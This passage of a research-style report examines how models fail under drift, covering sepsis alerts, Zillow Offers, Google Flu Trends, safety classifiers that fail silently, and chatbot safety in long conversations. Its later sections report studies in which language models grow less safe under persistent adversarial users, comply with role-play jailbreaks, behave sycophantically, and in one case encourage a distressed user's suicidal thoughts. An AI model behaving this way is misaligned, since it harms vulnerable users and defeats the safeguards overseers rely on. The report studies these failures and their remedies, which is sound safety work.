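apart from logarithms, where K is the total drift in the distribution of the model's errors. K/T is the average drift per step, so this is the same cube-root law as for the learner with a window. They also prove that no method of this type can do better in the worst case. With N sudden changes in place of smooth drift, the average gap is about √((N + 1)/T), or 2% for three changes in 10,000 steps. But this is still an average over time. If coverage falls to zero for 200 of those steps, the average gap rises by only 1.8 points.

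### Variation budgets

K is a *variation budget*, a limit on the total change over a period, like the one Gao and colleagues set for machines with rare jumps. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses one to analyse web agents that learn skills while websites change. If an agent learns from its last W episodes, each change stays in its window for at most W episodes, so the total staleness over all episodes is at most W times the budget. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) separates a learner's error into a sampling term, which shrinks like 1/√T, and a term for the average drift per step, which collecting more data does not reduce.

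In *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems*, Lin, Preiss and colleagues (2022) also use a budget to analyse a controller that adjusts its own settings during use. They measure how far these settings are from a point where small adjustments no longer help. Over T steps, the average of this measure is at most of order √((1 + V)/T), where V is the total change in the machine, its costs and the available controllers. The average shrinks as T grows if V stays fixed, but it need not shrink if V grows in proportion to T. They also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a system that is stable with fixed settings remains stable when the settings change slowly enough, much as in the slow-variation theorem.

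*Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Yu, Gupta and Wierman, 2023) studies a controller that doesn't know the machine's equations. At each step the controller picks a model consistent with its latest observation, but the machine may have changed by the time it acts. In the paper's bound, the effect of an old disturbance is proportional to c^D × ρˢ, where s is the number of steps since the disturbance, D is the total change in the machine over that time, and ρ is less than 1. If the machine changes by δ at every step, the product is (c^δ ρ)ˢ, which shrinks only if δ is less than ln(1/ρ)/ln c (taking c to be greater than 1), so under steady drift the limit on total change amounts to a limit on the change per step.

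A budget limits the total amount of change, but not how suddenly it happens. Over 10,000 steps, a budget of 1 allows a drift of 0.0001 per step, but it also allows a single jump to a completely different distribution. The guarantee on average error may be the same in both cases, but after the jump the errors affect whoever uses the system before it adapts.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

Rip van Winkle hears the right answer every time before he goes back to sleep. The adaptive conformal rule also needs the right answer, because it cannot compute errₜ without knowing whether the prediction set missed it. Electricity and share prices are known within a day, but harm from a chatbot's medical advice may appear months later or never be discovered.

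If labels arrive L steps late, even the newest usable example comes from a distribution up to ΔL away from the current one. In the first row of the table above, a delay of 10,000 cases can add as much as 0.10 to an error of 0.09. Labelling only a sample also increases the error, because the distribution drifts further between labelled cases. If reviewers check one reply in a hundred, the drift per labelled example is 100 times larger and the error grows by a factor of the cube root of 100, from 0.09 to 0.41.

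Wrong labels can leave the guarantee formally true but misleading. Suppose the adaptive rule holds the recorded miss rate at 10%, but the human or machine grader overlooks a third of the real misses. The true rate is then 15%, which no one could detect from the record alone.

The window bounds also require a limit on the drift rate, or at least on how far the distribution has moved within the window. Attackers have no reason to obey such a limit, and even an ordinary user can change the subject completely in one message. Helmbold and Long let an adversary choose how the right rule changes, but only before seeing any of the random examples, so their model doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the system's replies. Many of the results, including those of Mazzetto and Upfal, Ma and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues, also assume that cases are independent. Separate patients may be nearly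 independent, but successive messages in a conversation are not, because each depends on the replies before it.

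## What happened when deployed prediction models met fast change?

Hospitals, a property company and Google have all relied on prediction models while conditions changed much faster than usual. These cases are less conclusive than a theorem, because nobody can rerun the events more slowly to see whether the same model would have coped. But the dates show how long people took to notice a problem, and in some cases the figures suggest whether slower change would have done less harm.

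### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals therefore run software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. One widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model from the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score and sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

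In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was concept drift, because a fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in January could easily mean COVID-19 in April.

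In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
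| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients who set off an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case, then more than doubled in three weeks. Part of the rise had nothing to do with errors, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day spread over the remaining patients would give a share of 14%, while the actual share was 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from a change in who was in hospital and how ill they were.

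Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of these alerts were correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave later needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines mainly for bacterial infections.

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported that there were too many. By then, the average share of patients with alerts across all 24 hospitals had been clearly above normal for a week or two.

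Coverage is the cause that fits best, since nobody could have tested the model on COVID-19 patients before there were any. Speed also mattered, because the patients changed faster than people could review and update the software. In a slower epidemic, each patient would have been just as likely to set off a false alert, but the hospital could have changed the threshold or asked for a retrained model before the alerts became a burden.

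### Was the sepsis model reliable before the pandemic?

This diagnosis assumes that the model had worked well under ordinary conditions, which is doubtful. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced the tool since 2017, and that it did not need prior review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers at Michigan later examined almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the algorithm missed two thirds of the sepsis cases in those data and often raised false alarms. The pandemic therefore made an already weak model worse, or at least more disruptive.

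A later analysis suggests that the model may have been weak partly because it was picking up doctors' own suspicions. It did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatments or medical tests, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture probably already suspects an infection, so software that uses the order as a clue can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. Such software also depends on doctors' habits, which a pandemic can change within days.

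Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy here, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so the new version ranked patients fairly well everywhere. But the results varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false, so the study advises each hospital to run its own validation. Even then, a pass covers only the conditions at that hospital when the model was tested.

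Conditions also change during a single stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* followed a sepsis model that repeatedly updated its predictions during 31,951 hospital stays. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An evaluation that keeps only each patient's highest score hides this difference and can also make the model look better than it is. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so patients with sepsis may have many more chances to get a high score.

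Even software that produces random scores would have an AUC of 0.8 if every patient with sepsis had 20 scores, everyone else had 5, and each patient were judged by their highest score. The patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum in 20 out of 25 comparisons, on average. Evaluators can reduce this bias by counting scores only until sepsis begins, or by judging each prediction separately.

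### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, publishes automatic estimates of what homes are worth. In 2018 it also began buying, renovating and reselling homes under the name Zillow Offers. This business needed accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. Zillow Group (2021) told investors that it had tested the idea with historical data and many simulations, and had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of break-even on the homes it sold.

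The company had already misjudged one sudden change. In spring 2020, like many other businesses, it expected the pandemic to reduce demand. Fortune (2022) reports that it prepared for a stagnant housing market and halved the fees it charged estate agents for customer introductions. Instead, a historic housing boom began that summer. This business planning mistake is not evidence that an algorithm failed, but it shows that the recent past was a poor guide to demand in the following months.

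The larger failure came in 2021. Zillow made 5.76% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, but by November it expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. That was a swing of 11 to 13 percentage points in half a year, and the plan allowed a band only 4 points wide. The forecasts were wrong in both directions. According to court papers described in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the first error came in June, when the algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising and Zillow bought fewer homes than planned. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reports, and many of the homes it bought had cost more than it now expected to sell them for.

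On 18 October 2021 Zillow Group stopped signing contracts to buy homes, and on 2 November it decided to close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its annual report for 2021, *Form 10-K*, lists a $407.9 million write-down that year for homes bought at too high a price. In November the company's corrected forecast was for a further $240 million to $265 million of losses on homes in the fourth quarter, but it later reported that these losses were smaller than expected.

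Could the speed of the change have caused this? A simple forecaster shows how it might. Suppose it assumes that prices will keep rising at their present pace. It is then right at every constant rate of growth, whether 0% or 2% a month. If monthly growth falls by c percentage points each month, however, the forecast for h months ahead is too high by about

½ch² percent.

With c = 0.2, the error is 0.9% after three months and 3.6% after six. If the same slowdown took twice as long, the six-month error would be only 1.8%, within Zillow's 2-point allowance. This would therefore be a rate failure, caused by the speed of the slowdown. Renovation delays are dangerous because, under the formula, a home that takes twice as long to sell has four times the forecasting error.

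Zillow's pricing models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether they failed in this way. The published median errors of its estimates, 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes, are not enough to tell, because they compare estimates with current prices and Zillow Offers needed to predict future ones. Errors on individual homes also largely cancel out when a company buys thousands, because some estimates are too high and others too low. But a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home in the same direction, so buying more homes increases the loss.

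Some overpayment may have come from which owners accepted offers. Zillow told investors that it bought from only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so homes that a company overvalues will be overrepresented among those it buys. This can happen in a calm market too, and a test on a random sample of homes would not reveal it.

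Management decisions provide another explanation. In court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court, a group of investors allege that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and began an internal programme, "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also say that Zillow cut the work and pay it offered contractors, and that unfinished homes piled up because many contractors turned the jobs down. Paying 7% more for a home could turn a break-even sale into the loss that Zillow expected, even if the algorithm made no error.

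These are allegations. In September 2025 an appeals court upheld the decision that the investors could sue as a group, but it did not have to decide whether their whole account was true. Zillow itself cited a combination of unpredictable prices, shortages of labour and supplies, and limits on how many homes it could process. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, acknowledged that the company could have blamed exceptional events and adjusted its models, but said it would be naive to assume there would be no more such events.

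The Zillow case comes closer to a rate failure than the sepsis alerts do, but it does not establish one, because an unprecedented rise in prices is also a coverage problem and the raised offers may account for much of the loss. The evidence is clearer that Zillow learned about its mistakes late. The true result of a purchase, which learning theory calls the label, appears only when the home sells, months after the prediction, so the company could buy thousands more homes before it had the evidence to correct its forecasts.

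### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but with a delay of one or two weeks. Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's records, kept the 45 that matched best, and combined them in a linear model. Initial reports called the estimates 97% accurate against the CDC's data, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak-tracking tools.

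Google's developers compared 50 million search queries with only 1,152 historical data points, so some queries were bound to match by accident. They had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise in winter just as flu does. The model was therefore partly detecting winter, but no one could tell this from its good match with past flu seasons, because flu had usually come in winter.

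In 2009 the H1N1 virus, or swine flu, spread outside the normal flu season, and Google Flu Trends missed the first wave, which was a coverage failure. Google had a new model ready in September. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that this model used data from the start of the pandemic. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it tracked the second wave better. Retraining took several months but was still fast enough, because the next wave came after the update.

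The second failure developed more slowly. Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, some of its estimates were more than twice the CDC's, and its estimated peak came three weeks late.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than news stories about flu. The stories may have led healthy people to search for flu, but a brief panic cannot explain two years of errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not rise. By changing the search engine, Google's engineers also changed the conditions under which its flu prediction model operated.

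This time, there was enough data to reveal the problem despite the speed of change, because the correct figures kept arriving within two weeks. Even if all eight weeks without an overestimate had come first, the first 30 weeks would have included 22 overestimates. An unbiased model with independent errors would produce that many less than 1% of the time. Flu Trends' errors were similar from one week to the next, so a careful monitor would have needed somewhat more data. Google nevertheless kept the 2009 model and announced its next changes only in October 2013. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

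Even during this period, the search data were of some use. In tests on new data, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.31 for a simple projection from older CDC figures. A model that combined the two and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. Regularly comparing Flu Trends' estimates with CDC figures could have kept the service useful.

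### Slower ageing, and models that change their own data

Most changes are less dramatic than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list many that can make a medical model less accurate. Some take years, such as the spread of statins, which lower the risk of heart disease and so make older risk models inaccurate. Others can take effect in a day, such as when a routine update to hospital software changes what a variable means or a laboratory adopts a more sensitive blood test. Slow changes leave more time to fix the model, but they may be harder to notice because no single week looks unusual.

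A model can also cause the change. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers used intensive care data to study models that predict death and acute kidney injury. Using such models could reduce their later accuracy and that of other models.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients with a certain set of readings would normally develop a kidney injury. A model flags all 100, doctors treat them early, and only 10 develop one. The hospital then retrains the model on its new records, in which only 10% of patients with these readings developed a kidney injury. The retrained model therefore rates such patients as low-risk and stops flagging them. Doctors go back to ordinary care, and 40 of the next 100 patients develop a kidney injury. A second model trained on the same records can make the same mistake, even though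 it wasn't used in the original decisions.

This is close to a history failure. The records are accumulated state, shaped by both the model and the hospital, and the problem would arise even if they changed slowly. Testing the first model on old patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients' care did not depend on the model. Retraining is the usual remedy for an outdated model, but here retraining on the altered records produces a worse one. The evidence comes from a simulation, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in real hospitals.

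### Safety classifiers when the underlying model changes

The safety filters around language models could age in the same way. A language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents it. A developer can train a small safety classifier to recognise harmful text from these numbers. If the developer then updates the language model, the same text produces different numbers from those the classifier learned from.

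In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and embedded them with two Qwen models. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the comments and tested it on 20%. With unchanged embeddings, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

They then altered the test embeddings while keeping the classifier fixed. In the main version, they added random noise to every number in each embedding and rescaled the result to length 1. Noise with a standard deviation σ below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 the AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had confidence above 0.8.

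Sahoo and colleagues call these silent failures and warn that ordinary monitoring may miss them. A monitor that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would miss most of the errors. But a fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 over the 2,000 test comments is far too large to be chance, so a monitor that compared the average with its earlier value should detect the change. It would need correctly labelled examples to measure how much accuracy had been lost.

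The changes were also larger than the paper describes. By the paper's own formula, noise of σ = 0.02 in all 896 entries turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, not the stated one degree or so. A typical entry in such an embedding is only about 0.033, so the noise is more than half that size. The one-degree figure applies only to another version of the test, in which every embedding moves by the same small amount in one fixed direction.

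That other version adds the same vector to every embedding, which adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier. Toxic comments should then still rank above harmless ones, and the AUC should hardly change, although a fixed threshold might stop working. But Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUC fell to around chance for all their types of drift at the largest sizes, and their formulas do not explain why a shared shift would do this.

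None of this drift came from real model updates. The paper's appendix says that real updates may change embeddings differently, and lists the size of those changes as an open question. Independent noise moves the embeddings of two nearly identical comments in unrelated directions. After a real update, the same new model embeds both comments, so their embeddings may shift more consistently, and a classifier retrained on them might recover most of its accuracy.

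The paper also reports that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% less distinct in the embeddings of Qwen-4B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, than in those of Qwen-0.6B. But Qwen-0.6B is much smaller, so the difference may come from size instead of training.

If real updates do have this effect, the safety check fails because nobody tested the classifier on the new embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update and keeping a labelled test set to check it. The speed of change then matters as it did in the hospitals, because a developer who releases updates faster than the team can retrain and check the classifier will run the new model with an untested one.

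## Does a language model's safe behaviour last through a changing conversation?

A chatbot can become less safe within a single conversation, without any update to the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

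This can happen without any rapid change. The user's situation may stay the same while the text in the context window keeps growing. OpenAI's example is therefore a history failure, as are most of the failures found in long conversations. One study reports that sudden changes are especially harmful, which would suggest a rate failure, but its result has other possible explanations.

### What OpenAI changed

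OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test made of long conversations that OpenAI selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with the related problem of requests that look harmless by themselves but dangerous given something the user wrote earlier. The model does not normally see messages from separate conversations, so OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

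OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of such context. On internal tests designed to be hard, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If "50%" means a relative increase in safe responses, the earlier rate was at most two thirds, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. The model would then have failed to respond safely in at least a third of the hard self-harm conversations before the update. This doesn't contradict the 95% estimate, since the tests were different, but it suggests that measured reliability in long conversations depends heavily on which conversations the tester picks. Neither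 figure measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Safety summaries also complicate the usual remedy for history failures, which is to clear the system's state from time to time. Starting a new conversation removes text that may have weakened the safeguards, but also the warning signs. A summary keeps only the warning signs. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which can carry over into later conversations.

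### The same goal for a hundred messages

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how much safe behaviour declines when a user persists. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on one harmful request about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the original goal. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

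The short conversations covered every branch of a tree with two replies to each message and two messages after each reply. The long conversations had 51 replies each, and there were 2,500 of them for each model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
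| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Something earlier in the conversation must contribute to the decline, either by affecting later replies directly or by changing what the user asks next. More chances to fail can't fully explain it. If every reply had the same independent 10% chance of being unsafe, a longer conversation would contain more unsafe replies, but 90% of the 51st replies would still be safe.

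To check the second possibility, Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the user's messages, which generally became milder. After about message 30 or 40, the classifier rated around half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The goal also never changed, so fast change is an unlikely cause of the worsening replies, and accumulated history is a more likely one.

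Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that this evidence has gaps. A mild message can still further a harmful goal by referring back to something earlier. The classifier may also score a late reply more harshly because of the text before it. The experiment covers only two requests and fairly small models, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

One way a conversation's history could affect a model's behaviour is through the model's own earlier replies. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour in one reply makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They ordered questions from existing datasets so that neighbouring questions were similar, then counted how often a behaviour continued or stopped. On one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after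 a non-refusal. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted less strongly than refusal, and factual errors persisted least.

These numbers describe a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present one. The influence of the first reply shrinks by a factor of 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 each turn, so only about 6% of it remains after five turns. By then, a model that starts by refusing would be close to its long-run refusal rate of about 77%. Salmani and Lewis's models were still getting worse long after that, so persistence from one reply to the next probably doesn't fully explain their decline.

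Some of the persistence may come from the similarity of neighbouring questions rather than from memory, since a model with no memory would also tend to treat similar questions alike. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing, the carry-over largely disappeared. They conclude that history has less influence in a conversation without a coherent topic. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. If their conclusion is right, an abrupt change of subject could even make a model safer by reducing the influence of earlier turns.

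### Do sudden changes do more harm?

*Beyond Continuity* (2026) points out that most research on long conversations assumes a steady topic, although real users routinely switch without warning. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tried to separate how fast a conversation changes from how far it moves overall. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, they sent up to eight follow-up messages to try to change it. The data contain 36,951 turns.

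They converted each user message into an embedding, e, and measured the change from one message to the next as

change at turn t = 1 − cos(eₜ₋₁, eₜ).

This is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It serves as the drift rate per turn. Adding up all the changes so far gives the total change, which measures the distance covered. (A third measure compares the new message with the whole conversation before it.)

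The analysis borrows survival methods from medicine, with a model's first wrong answer in place of a patient's death. A conversation that is still correct after eight follow-ups counts as having survived at least that long. The *hazard* is the chance of failing at a given round after surviving all the earlier ones. With a hazard of 20% in every round, for example, 17% of conversations would survive all eight. The standard Cox model writes the hazard as

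h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h₀(t) is the hazard that all conversations share at round t and x is a measurement such as the change between messages. The hazard ratio, e^β, is the factor by which one extra unit of x multiplies the risk.

For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio for the change between consecutive messages was about 4.7. In a second type of model, which predicts the time to failure directly, one unit of such change cut GPT-4o's expected survival time to about 15% of its previous length. Total change, by contrast, lengthened survival times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that the speed of change matters more than the total amount, and that models can adapt to gradual change. If so, this would be the clearest sign of a rate failure in chatbots.

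However, the study measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer, not whether it behaves safely. The follow-ups contain no harmful requests. A model might give up a correct answer about chemistry as soon as a user objects and still refuse dangerous requests, or the reverse.

Abruptness is also hard to separate from the type of message. All the follow-ups come from eight fixed templates. In some, the user disagrees or asks whether the model is sure. In others, the user appeals to emotion, expertise or majority opinion, and in two, the user proposes a particular wrong answer. There are only 56 ordered pairs of different templates, and the distance between the two messages in each pair is nearly the same in every conversation. A large change may therefore mean only that a particular kind of message came next. If that kind is especially persuasive, the analysis would mistake an effect of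 content for an effect of speed. Only an experiment that varies the speed while keeping the messages the same could separate the two.

The evidence that total change helps is even weaker, because a large total can be a result of long survival rather than its cause. The model that predicts survival time uses summaries of whole conversations, so a conversation that lasts eight rounds has seven changes to add up, while one that fails at round two has only one.

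The Cox model avoids that problem because it compares conversations at the same round, but differences in which conversations remain can still bias its estimates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 conversations, the language model is sure of its answer in 50 and unsure in the other 50. The first group gets an abrupt challenge that overturns 40 of the unsure answers, and the second gets a mild one that overturns 10. If half the remaining unsure answers fail in the next round, the failure rate is 8% in the first group and 22% in the second. The group with more total change now looks safer, but only because the abrupt challenge had already removed most of its unsure answers.

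One of the paper's own results also conflicts with the idea that total change protects against failure. Li and colleagues report that conversations in the top quarter for total change failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 rounds or more. They may have mislabelled this top quarter, since they give the same 4.2 rounds for the conversations that their basic Cox model rated as riskiest.

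Prediction doesn't require knowing the cause, so the measurements can still be useful. Li and colleagues turned their survival-time model into a monitor and tested it on 140 recorded conversations. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the others. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 32% of the other conversations.

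### Movement away from the assistant

A language model first learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker. Later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far a model moves from that default during a conversation by looking for changes inside the model.

The researchers used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answered 240 questions under five instructions for each character. For every character that a model played convincingly, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Each character's average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points differed most along a line from fantastical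 characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average of the role-playing points to the point for the default assistant. A model's position along it can be calculated as a single number for any reply. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests, which is evidence that the axis affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

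Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. The number of turns alone cannot explain this, since equally long conversations about code had little effect.

The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on its previous position. If so, some of the movement is a coverage failure, because a tester could reveal it by sending the same message at the start of a new conversation. But a message late in a conversation usually reflects what came before, and the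 calculation did not include the model's previous position, so the earlier conversation may still matter.

The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a dealer in illegal financial information, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. The assistant persona therefore resembles a stable state with a weak pull, although the conversation's subject seems to influence where the model settles.

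Lu and colleagues tested whether models further from the assistant are more likely to give harmful replies. They gave the models a character and a harmless question, followed by a harmful request, and combined 2,750 of these openings with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between a model's distance from the assistant in its first reply and its rate of harmful second replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the character made a large difference. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

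In this experiment, an explicit instruction moved the models in one step. Evidence about gradual movement comes from individual conversations. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. Llama moved slowly away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

### Limiting the movement

To keep models near the assistant, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the activations h with

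h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. With v scaled to length 1 and τ = 10, a reply at position 12 stays as it is, while one at position 7 moves up to 10. Everything not related to the axis is unchanged. The best results came from setting τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their data, which was close to the assistant's usual position.

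Tests of capping on Qwen and Llama used attacks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, attacks of this kind succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three original models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%.

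Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best settings from many, so the reported trade-off may be slightly too favourable. The tests also leave out creative writing, where a user may want the model to abandon its usual voice. Capping requires access to the model's internals, and these experiments don't show how well it works on the largest commercial models or on models that reason at length before answering.

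When Lu and colleagues replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models encouraged users to seek contact with other people and recognised signs of serious distress. But the replays reused the user's original messages, and a real user would have reacted to the safer replies. Capping limits the model's state directly, so it may help whether an untested subject, a long history or a sudden change moved that state.

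### Where conversations settle

A conversation between two models can move a long way without any new input. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When models debated copies of themselves, their replies started in similar places but gradually moved towards regions characteristic of each model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states a dynamical system settles into.

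One of Ko and Geiping's measures gives little support for this. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. This ratio is always above 1, and is 2 for two identical clouds of points, yet they read any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. Half of the eight models with reported values scored below 2. Better evidence is that repeated runs with different random seeds ended in comparable places, and that discussions without assigned sides also separated by model.

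Pairs of different models usually ended up closer together than they would have alone, by 24% on average. One partner often moved much more than the other. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does.

Ko and Geiping measured changes in style and opinion, not harmful behaviour. Still, the topic stayed the same in each debate, so the changes came from the accumulated conversation, as in a history failure. Their findings also mean that the result of a safety test with a simulated user depends partly on which two models are paired. Salmani and Lewis used a copy of the tested model as the user, so a different simulated user might have produced a faster or slower decline. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using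 three different models as users, and all three produced the same pattern.

### How current models score over several turns

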